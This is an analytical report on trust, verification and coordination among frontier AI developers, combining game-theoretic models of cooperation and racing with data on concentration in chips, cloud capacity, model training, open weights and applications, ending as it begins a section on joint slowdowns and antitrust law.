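# Trust and Coordination Among AI Providers When Capability Is Concentrated or Dispersed

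## Who has to trust whom, and why the number of developers matters

Trust among AI providers is the willingness of companies, governments and customers to act on what an AI company tells them about its systems when they cannot fully check it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, knows things outsiders don't, such as how capable its unreleased models are, what went wrong in testing, and how much of its computing power goes to safety research. A provider, which offers AI models to others whether or not it trained them, knows which model it is actually running and what it has changed. Other people make decisions that depend on these facts, and they mostly have to take the company's word for them.

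How serious that is depends partly on how many companies can do the work. Capability is concentrated when very few developers can build the most capable models, and dispersed when many independent developers can build or run models near the best. Real markets lie somewhere between. Market shares are only a rough guide to where, since a company can sell a great deal of AI without being able to train a frontier model. Open weights, which are model parameters a developer publishes for anyone to download and run, complicate the count further because thousands may run a model that one company built.

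### Four relations of trust

Rival developers ask one another for restraint. They may promise to keep up spending on safety, pass on warnings, or deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety work can catch up, which people in the industry call pacing. In an early example from 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to artificial general intelligence first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) cite this promise in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as a step against a race to the bottom on safety. Work in progress is the main thing rivals cannot see. Anyone can test a released model, but a developer can train a much stronger one and keep it in-house for months. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this gap between released and in-house systems in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

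Developers and states make promises to each other. The developer promises that its models are as safe as it says, that it will report dangerous capabilities, and that it will keep within whatever limits apply. Officials cannot see the tests it skipped or the results it left out. Even full access would leave some doubt. Askell and colleagues point out that developers may misjudge how risky their own systems are, and that a regulator who cannot assess the risk may be far too strict or far too lax. The state promises to use a model only in agreed ways and to apply its rules evenly, but a developer can seldom observe what an army or a ministry does with a model inside its own networks.

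A business customer cannot inspect the service it buys and sees only the output and the bill. It relies on the provider to run the model it paid for, announce changes, look after its data and keep the service going. The customer could wait for failures to show up, but that is poor protection when failures are rare or irreversible.

States make promises to other states about what they will not build and what they will not do with a lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) concerns commitments that a state with powerful AI could make about using it, so that weaker countries need not fear for their sovereignty, but it leaves several of the technical problems open. A doubting state cannot see a covert training run or a copied set of model weights, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls verification impossible for that reason. That seems too strong. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI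 Research* (2026) treats verification as a design problem, with an international authority and inspectors, and notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can advance the frontier. It also expects AI to automate much of this research, which would presumably make the scarcity of experts less useful for verifying restrictions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rivalry adds to the difficulty, because racing tends to promote secrecy and make joint safety work between the United States and China harder.

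### Grounds for belief

Reputation is the easiest basis for believing a company. It rests on past conduct and on what the company would lose if a falsehood came to light, so it works best where failures are frequent and visible. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should push AI companies to prevent many kinds of ordinary accident, because customers notice them. Catastrophes are rare and highly uncertain, and money spent on preventing them brings no reliable advantage over competitors. A clean record is therefore decent evidence that a company is reliable day to day, but very weak evidence about its risk of catastrophe.

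Disclosure is a company's own account of its test results, its reasons for a release decision, or its safety policy. It can be detailed and honest, but the company chooses what to include. An outside audit gives part of that choice to someone else. Its value depends on who appoints the auditor, what the auditor may examine, whether anyone hears about a bad result, and what question the audit is meant to answer. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which commits them to layers of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. An auditor could therefore confirm that the companies had met every commitment without telling a rival how fast the others are going.

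Technical proof uses evidence from mathematics or hardware instead of a person's judgement. In remote attestation, for example, hardware signs a statement about which software it is running. Such proofs are hard to fake but narrow, since knowing which software is running does not establish that it is safe. Verification here means checking a claim or promise with evidence that the party making it does not fully control. Audits and technical proofs both count as verification, but disclosure alone does not.

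Legal compulsion changes the consequences of lying or keeping silent. Askell and colleagues show how it affects the other grounds for belief by comparing two schemes of industry self-regulation, the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Most observers consider the nuclear scheme more successful. A likely reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government body that can monitor the programme and impose real sanctions. Responsible Care had no such backing. States have no comparable body above them, so in dealing with one another they have to rely on the other grounds for belief and the threat of retaliation.

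### Why small numbers help, and how slow detection undoes it

When employees of the leading companies called for a slowdown in July 2026, they said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players meet repeatedly, the prospect of losing future cooperation can deter them from defecting. The simplest version of this argument comes from cartel theory, where the number of players has a definite effect.

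Suppose n equal developers have an agreement that produces a gain of 1 each period, which they share equally. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole gain for L periods, until the others find out. The agreement then collapses, and no one gains anything more from it. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of gain a period from now. A patient developer has a δ close to 1.

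Keeping the agreement brings 1/n in every period, which is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) today. Breaking it brings 1 for L periods, worth (1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ). The factor 1 − δ cancels, and keeping the agreement pays if

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The table gives the lowest discount factor that satisfies this.

| Developers | Detection after 1 period | After 4 periods | After 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
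| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Having few developers helps a lot when breaches are detected quickly. Three developers need a discount factor of 0.67, while ten need 0.90, because a defector in a group of ten gives up a tenth of the gain to take all of it. But if three developers take four periods to notice a breach, they also need 0.90, the same as ten developers with quick detection.

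The same condition also determines how long a monitoring delay a group can tolerate. At a discount factor of 0.95, three developers can tolerate a delay of nearly eight periods, but ten can tolerate only about two. A small group can therefore cope with slower or less perfect monitoring, within limits. If its members can conceal months of work, it may be less able to sustain cooperation than a larger group that works in the open.

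Some of these assumptions favour cooperation. Everyone recognises a breach when it surfaces, and nobody is tempted to forgive it. In practice, it may be unclear whether a developer has broken a promise to develop carefully. The developers are also assumed to be equally patient. If they differ, cooperation requires even the least patient to be patient enough, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone desperate. The assumption that a defector captures the whole gain at once works against cooperation, since a real defector rarely would. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, place the number of competitors first among the factors relevant to collusion, but the evidence is mixed on whether actual cartels form more readily among few firms.

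### When one breach can win the race

A bigger weakness is that the argument assumes the defector can still be punished later. Suppose that breaking the agreement gives a developer a probability q of a decisive lead, after which it keeps the entire gain for good. The condition for cooperation becomes δ^L × (1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n, and if q is greater than 1/n, no amount of patience is enough. That threshold is one in three for three developers and one in ten for ten, so cooperation is still easier to sustain with fewer developers.

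Whether AI offers leads of that kind is an open question. Askell and colleagues note that if progress is very rapid, responsible development may resemble a game played once, even without a sudden jump in capability. A race with no finish line, in which companies keep overtaking one another, would be closer to the repeated game.

The time available to respond may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries during which computing power keeps growing, so a country advancing in secret needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In the worked example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins and 5.74 months two years into it. Voluntary cooperation remains supportable through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules cooperation out from the start. These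 are scenario numbers, not estimates of any country's position, but they illustrate why a detection lag that is acceptable at signing may not stay acceptable.

Fudenberg and Koh include the risk of disaster, which is the reason for wanting restraint but has not been discussed so far. Two profit-seeking firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. A firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI model, after a lag L.

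In the simplest case, the risk per unit of time is constant once capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race however short the lag is. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can hold at any lag, because each firm has enough reason of its own to hold back. Between these cutoffs, pacing holds only up to some maximum lag, because a firm that speeds up secretly builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can detect it and respond. That maximum is quite sensitive to the risk. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and raising the risk from 0.6 to 0.9 lengthens the maximum lag about sevenfold.

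This gives outside assessors a role that has little to do with judging safety. Anyone who reports on internal progress before deployment shortens the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, as one example. A shorter lag would not be enough, because joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so two firms that could sustain pacing may race just because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), describes a related situation in which the risk is high and each firm would prefer to stop if, and only if, its rival stops.

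### The race model

In the best-known formal argument that more developers mean more danger, the danger arises even if nobody breaks an agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

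A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own choice.

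When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each unit of that chance is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger its own shortcut adds.

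Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where teams know only their own capability and the case where they know everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What the teams know | 3 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 53% | 82% |

In every row, the risk is higher with more teams, and with three teams it also rises with more knowledge. The reason is clearest when all capabilities are public. The leading team then only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, so it takes more risk the closer the runner-up is.

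Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, though neither is ever safer than teams knowing no one's capability, including their own.

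This is consistent with the repeated game, where seeing what rivals do makes restraint possible, because the two arguments concern different situations. In the race model, the teams choose once, the winner takes the prize, and there is no promise to monitor or enforce. A team can then use information only to judge how hard it has to race. Once there is an agreement, teams can also use information to check whether the others are keeping it. But a promise to slow down is a promise about capability, so the evidence that would reassure a rival also reveals how close the race is. Publishing that evidence without an agreement in place could do harm.

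Later models mostly support the claim about the number of developers, though through different mechanisms. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In Gan's calibration, which again uses assumed inputs, three racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on research spending. Adding laboratories in Gan's model makes each one race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research effort does not grow with their number.

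The same model has an exception when every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. All of them then slow to the coordinated pace, because none can get ahead and each bears the full hazard its research adds. Real open releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals too, so this is a limiting case. Still, it suggests that the contest for the lead causes the damage, and that many developers without such a contest would be less dangerous than their number implies.

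There is little laboratory evidence on behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), paired participants played rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development over an average of ten rounds, with supremacy going to whoever had taken the most steps. The experiment found that falling behind drove unsafe development. This suggests that developers close behind the leader are as much a concern as the number of developers, though anonymous players in a short game are very different from company boards.

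### Changing the payoffs

Askell and colleagues, all three of them at OpenAI when they wrote, ask what would make cooperation rational for companies in such a position. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable investment in safety while still competing on everything else. They start with two companies and four outcomes: a if both cooperate, b for a company that cooperates alone, c for one that defects alone, and d if both defect. A company that gives its rival a probability p of cooperating should cooperate itself if

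p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

There are therefore five ways to make cooperation more likely: raise p (high trust), raise a (shared upside), raise b (low exposure), lower c (low advantage) or lower d (shared downside). How much trust a company needs depends on the other four terms. Suppose a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 3. Cooperation then requires p above 0.6. If something reduces the loss to a company that cooperates alone, so that b rises to 2, p only has to exceed one third. If c rises to 12, no level of trust is enough.

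The number of companies also affects how much each must trust the others. Suppose a single defector is enough to spoil the arrangement and companies decide independently. To be 60% confident that everyone else will cooperate, a company in a group of three must believe each of the others is about 77% likely to do so. In a group of ten, the required likelihood rises to about 94%.

How closely matched the companies are may matter as much as how many there are. Askell and colleagues expect trust to be hardest between close frontrunners, because each has the most to gain from breaking an agreement and the most reason to suspect the others of doing so. Two evenly matched developers may therefore trust each other less than five with an established leader. Askell and colleagues recommend opening up gradually, in steps small enough that nobody gains much by cheating at any one of them. The later models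 support this advice insofar as they make detection time decisive, but they also suggest that a fast race may not leave enough time to build trust gradually.

Having only a few developers has drawbacks for everyone outside the group. If three developers are few enough to keep a promise to slow down, they are also few enough to keep a promise to raise prices. The two are hard to separate under antitrust law, where an agreement to pause may count as a restriction of output, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). A customer with three possible suppliers also has a weaker threat to leave than a customer with thirty, so suppliers have less reason to protect their reputations. A government that depends on one of three companies may hesitate to punish it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accordingly claim only that consolidation can improve welfare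 in some environments.

The question for the events of 2025 and 2026 is therefore whether having few developers made it easier for them to keep their promises to each other, and whether the customers and governments that depended on those developers had any better way to check what they were told.

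## How concentrated frontier AI is, from chips to applications

The number of AI companies differs from one part of the industry to another. Developers train models on specialised chips housed in data centres, and applications bring those models to users. One company designs most of the chips, five own most of the computing capacity, about three developers trade the lead in capability, and almost anyone can build an application.

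The frontier AI industry could plausibly be described as a near-monopoly, a small group of close rivals, or a widely dispersed field. In a near-monopoly, restraint would require only one company's decision, but outsiders would have no comparable company to check its claims against. A small group can make agreements and watch whether members keep them. If capability is widely dispersed, an agreement among the leaders leaves out too many companies that could build the same systems.

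### The concentration index

Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. In an invented market where five firms hold 35, 30, 20, 10 and 5 per cent, the squares are 1,225, 900, 400, 100 and 25, so the index is 2,650. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Since n equal firms score 10,000/n, the invented market is about as concentrated as one with 3.8 equal firms. Because the shares are squared, large firms account for most of the index, and any firm with more than about 42 per cent of a market takes it past 1,800 by itself.

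The index is a poor guide to whether an agreement would hold. In the repeated game with quick detection, each of n equal developers needed a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n. If developers share the gain in proportion to their market shares, a developer with share s needs at least 1 − s. The largest firm in the invented market needs only 0.65, but the smallest needs 0.95, as much as each firm in a market of twenty equals. A market can therefore look very concentrated and still contain a small developer with little reason to keep its word, at least if that developer can take the whole gain by breaking the agreement.

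### Chips

Nvidia's chips provide a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide most of the rest. Nvidia's share alone therefore puts the index at 3,600 or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, measures capacity as the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak speed, because a simple count would treat old and new chips alike. The conversion is approximate because chips also differ in memory and software.

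Chip manufacturing is more concentrated than chip design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips, but all depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their most advanced ones. Anthropic told prospective investors that TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). A new manufacturer would need years to build a comparable factory. Chinese developers are in an even weaker position, partly because of American export rules. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that finds China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

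Nvidia's lead in design looks less secure than its share suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, about three quarters of Google's computing capacity comes from its own chips, called TPUs, although the other large data-centre owners still rely mostly on Nvidia. Four or five customers have provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue since 2024, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI, and Google and Amazon can partly replace the Nvidia chips they buy with their own.

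Anthropic's contracts suggest that a large developer can do the same. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the total value of the deals named in the filing at $782–807 billion over about a decade. Google's TPUs account for slightly more than half of that and Nvidia chips for a little under a third. This makes Anthropic less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on Google, a direct competitor.

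### Data centres and cloud

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 25% and Meta about 10%. If the other three split the remaining 36% equally, the five companies would contribute about 1,160 to the index. Even with a very uneven split, their contribution would stay below 1,500 as long as Google remained the largest owner. Many smaller owners hold the rest of the capacity, so the index for all owners is probably below the 1,800 mark.

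A developer without data centres has fewer places to rent computing capacity than these figures suggest, because some owners, such as Meta, have no cloud division and do not rent out theirs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as almost certainly the three largest AI clouds, but it tracks chip ownership and does not give shares of the rental market. Newer companies such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda also rent out capacity, but to compete with the largest clouds they would have to match their budgets. The big data-centre owners spent $156.1 billion on capital investment in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected $770 billion for the year.

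Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October, provides the best evidence of how this concentration affects a developer. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' report on the filing. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of every dollar from these sales in 2025. Anthropic has also promised to pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the next decade, whether or not it uses the capacity. Moving its work elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Anthropic calls these companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns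 that they could favour their own models.

Amazon has an economic stake of roughly 9% in Anthropic, and Google has one of at least 6.6%. Neither stake gives control, because the strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares and a single share belonging to the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The cloud companies' leverage comes from supplying capacity and reaching customers. Still, Google gains financially when Anthropic does well, so it has slightly less reason to compete with Anthropic. The index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated, so it somewhat understates concentration.

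Anthropic also rents from a rival developer, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which has agreed to provide up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity into 2029. Once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a rival could remove a substantial part of Anthropic's computing power within about three months. This risk may help explain Anthropic's plans for its own data centres, which Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

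These relationships could help build trust, because a cloud company has to know how much capacity a customer rents, and growth in that capacity is some evidence of how fast a developer is moving. Rivals that had agreed to slow down would want that evidence. But the cloud companies that hold it also compete with the developers, and Anthropic already counts their ability to see its prices and commercial terms as a business risk.

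### The cost of training at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity, owned or rented, five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The total includes capacity used for research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
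| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

If these five were the whole market, the index would be about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal firms. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents, of which the five have about 38%. Measured against that total, they add only some 330 points to the index. The first figure measures competition among firms already at the frontier. The second is more relevant to whether a newcomer could get the chips to join them, and it suggests that the obstacle is more the price of outbidding other buyers than a physical shortage. By May 2026,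 when Epoch AI wrote, chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year.

That price is very high. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and it planned to spend around $50 billion on computing in 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $1 billion a month. Anthropic's share sale and the private placements alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which already supply Anthropic, were among the companies due to take part in the placements.

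Spending on this scale may also make it harder for a developer to slow down. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments had reached $895.4 billion by November, with about $70 billion due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the coming year's bills would take all of it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic would still owe the money. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. That could cover a pause of some months, but it might not be enough if the pause lasted long enough to drive customers away.

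Money and chips aren't enough to build the best models. Meta's estimated computing capacity at the end of 2025 was almost as large as Anthropic's, and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely. Yet in late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models in the ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. SpaceXAI has started renting out capacity that it could have used for training. Compute is necessary at the frontier, but skilled researchers and accumulated know-how presumably explain much of the remaining difference between developers.

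The group of frontier AI developers could become smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naïve illustration. The rate of chip production would limit the two companies' growth well before their share reached that level.

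### How often the lead changes

Leads in AI capability have been short since early 2024, which market shares do not show. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, topped the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder reports in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

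The autumn of 2026 followed the same pattern. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called this the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. In Artificial Analysis's ranking of 27 October, Opus 5.5 scored 58, Astra 57 and Argon 50. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and said it had taken first place with 59, as PYMNTS reports in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

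The release dates were even closer together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Carbon to the 10th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to the 18th. If that list is right, Carbon had already lost first place by the time it went on general sale.

This turnover is compatible with high concentration, since the lead can keep changing among the same three companies. The count of 17 also tracks models, so a developer that overtakes its own earlier model would presumably add to it. The changes do suggest a close race, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more risk the closer the runner-up is. A typical lead of seven weeks is also shorter than the time a developer can keep a finished model in-house, so the company at the top of a public ranking may not have the best model.

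### Open weights and the lag

Developers that publish their models' weights are not far behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared the best open and closed models on Epoch AI's index from January to May 2026. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the figure was three months.

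More recent evidence points to a wider gap, at least for some skills. In cybersecurity, the best open model of October 2026 scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart. When Artificial Analysis revised its ranking that month, the gap between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12. Tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the revised ranking's weight. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and open models may have benefited more from that. But Artificial Analysis also changed the mix of tasks, so the gap may have grown because the new tests require skills at which open models are worse. The 12-point figure also slightly understates the gap, because the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot, was not yet available to download. Moonshot planned to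 publish its weights in early November.

Behind it, DeepSeek and GLM models led among those already published, so the strongest open models in this ranking were all Chinese. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Chinese developers keep the weights of some models closed, as Alibaba did when it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026.

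All of these lags compare public release dates, which can understate how far ahead the leaders are. If the public gap is g months, and closed developers keep a finished model in-house for h months and open developers for k months, the gap between finished models is g + h − k months. With g at 4 and hypothetical values of 3 for h and 1 for k, the real lead is six months. The real lead would be smaller than the public gap if open developers waited longer, but closed developers have more reason to wait because their models tend to have more dangerous capabilities to test.

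Staged access, in which a developer releases a model or some of its capabilities only to selected customers, hides more of the lead. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass a verification programme can use it. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber in a similar way. Restricting access may also prolong the lead, since rivals cannot train on the outputs of a model they cannot use.

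The cause of open developers' lag matters more to a slowdown than its size. If closed developers agreed to halve their speed and open developers kept their current pace, a four-month gap would close in eight months and a seven-month gap in fourteen. Closed developers would then have to speed up again, bring open developers into the agreement, or give up the lead. But if open developers advance mainly by imitating closed ones, they would slow down too, and closed developers would have much longer before facing that choice. The most important unknown about this part of the market is probably how much of open developers' progress comes from imitation.

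Few companies can train a strong open model, but many can run one, and no one can recall the weights once others have copies. Distribution is still partly centralized through repositories such as Hugging Face, the largest for open models, which Nvidia has agreed to buy.

### Applications

Market shares among the companies that sell AI to businesses and consumers are hard to estimate from revenue, the natural measure. OpenAI has filed its prospectus only confidentially, and reports of its current revenue tend to rest on unnamed sources, so any comparison with Anthropic's published figures is uncertain.

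Surveys of usage are not much more reliable. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) gives Anthropic 32% of business use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, without naming the survey. If these figures are right, the three shares alone give an index of 2,049. OpenAI's share would also have fallen from 50% in 2023, which shows how quickly customers can move. In coding tools for businesses, PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, puts the share of Anthropic's Claude Code at 54% and argues that customers have built it too deeply into their work to replace it by switching models.

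Such figures cover the companies that supply models, but many more companies build on them. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and none provided more than 10%. Starting an application business takes little money, but the harder problem is that the supplier can become a competitor, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, or a competitor can buy the application, as SpaceX did with the coding tool Cursor.

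Prices have fallen, as one would expect from close rivals. In October OpenAI halved the price of its mid-tier model, and in November Anthropic made Fable 5.2 a fifth cheaper than its predecessor. These cuts are some evidence against the worry that a few developers would jointly keep prices high, but costs have also fallen, which weakens that evidence. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, compared with 12 cents a year earlier. Research absorbs much of that margin, so it is not a sign of collusion, but it leaves room for prices to fall further.

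Many customers who are free to leave their AI supplier would struggle to do so. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 American executives conducted earlier that year by Zapier, an automation company. In the poll, 47% said that their business would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier cut off service the next day, and just over a quarter relied on AI suppliers for nearly all their operations. Zapier sells software that connects such services, so it has an interest in the subject, but even if the true figures were half as high, many customers would be unable to punish a supplier by leaving.

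### Which description fits

None of the three descriptions fits the whole industry, and the evidence for each layer is uneven.

| Layer | Closest description | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacture | Near-monopoly | A second company making the most advanced chips in volume |
| Chip design | One dominant firm with growing rivals | More large developers switching to Google's or Amazon's chips |
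| Data centres and cloud | Small group | Developers building their own capacity, or the newer clouds failing |
| Frontier training | Small group of close rivals | A lasting hidden lead, or a developer dropping out |
| Open-weight models | A few makers, many users | Chinese developers keeping their best models closed |
| Applications | Many builders, few model suppliers | Developers taking over their customers' markets |

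The case that frontier AI is widely dispersed rests on open models, and it is stronger for capabilities that are a few months old than for the newest ones. An organisation has many options if it needs what the best model could do six months ago, but it has perhaps three suppliers for a capability that is new this month, and sometimes only one of them will sell to it.

The case for near-monopoly depends on AI systems coming to do most of the work of improving AI. A small lead could then grow without any release that would reveal it in public rankings. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to automate AI development in this way, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if they manage it first. A developer with such a lead would also have the most reason to keep it quiet. So far, the quick changes at the top of the rankings suggest that no company has turned a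 lead of this kind into lasting dominance. A developer staying ahead for much longer than o1's three months, particularly on tests with private questions, would be a reason to reconsider.

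## The attempt to slow development together, and antitrust law

In 2026 several leading AI developers said they wanted to slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced delays. Each company presented its delays as its own decision. A joint slowdown would have needed few participants, since about three developers trade the lead in capability. But each risked falling behind the others, and American antitrust law may treat such an agreement as a cartel.

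### From the employees' letter to the September essay

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, asked all developers to halt training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In June 2026 Anthropic's institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

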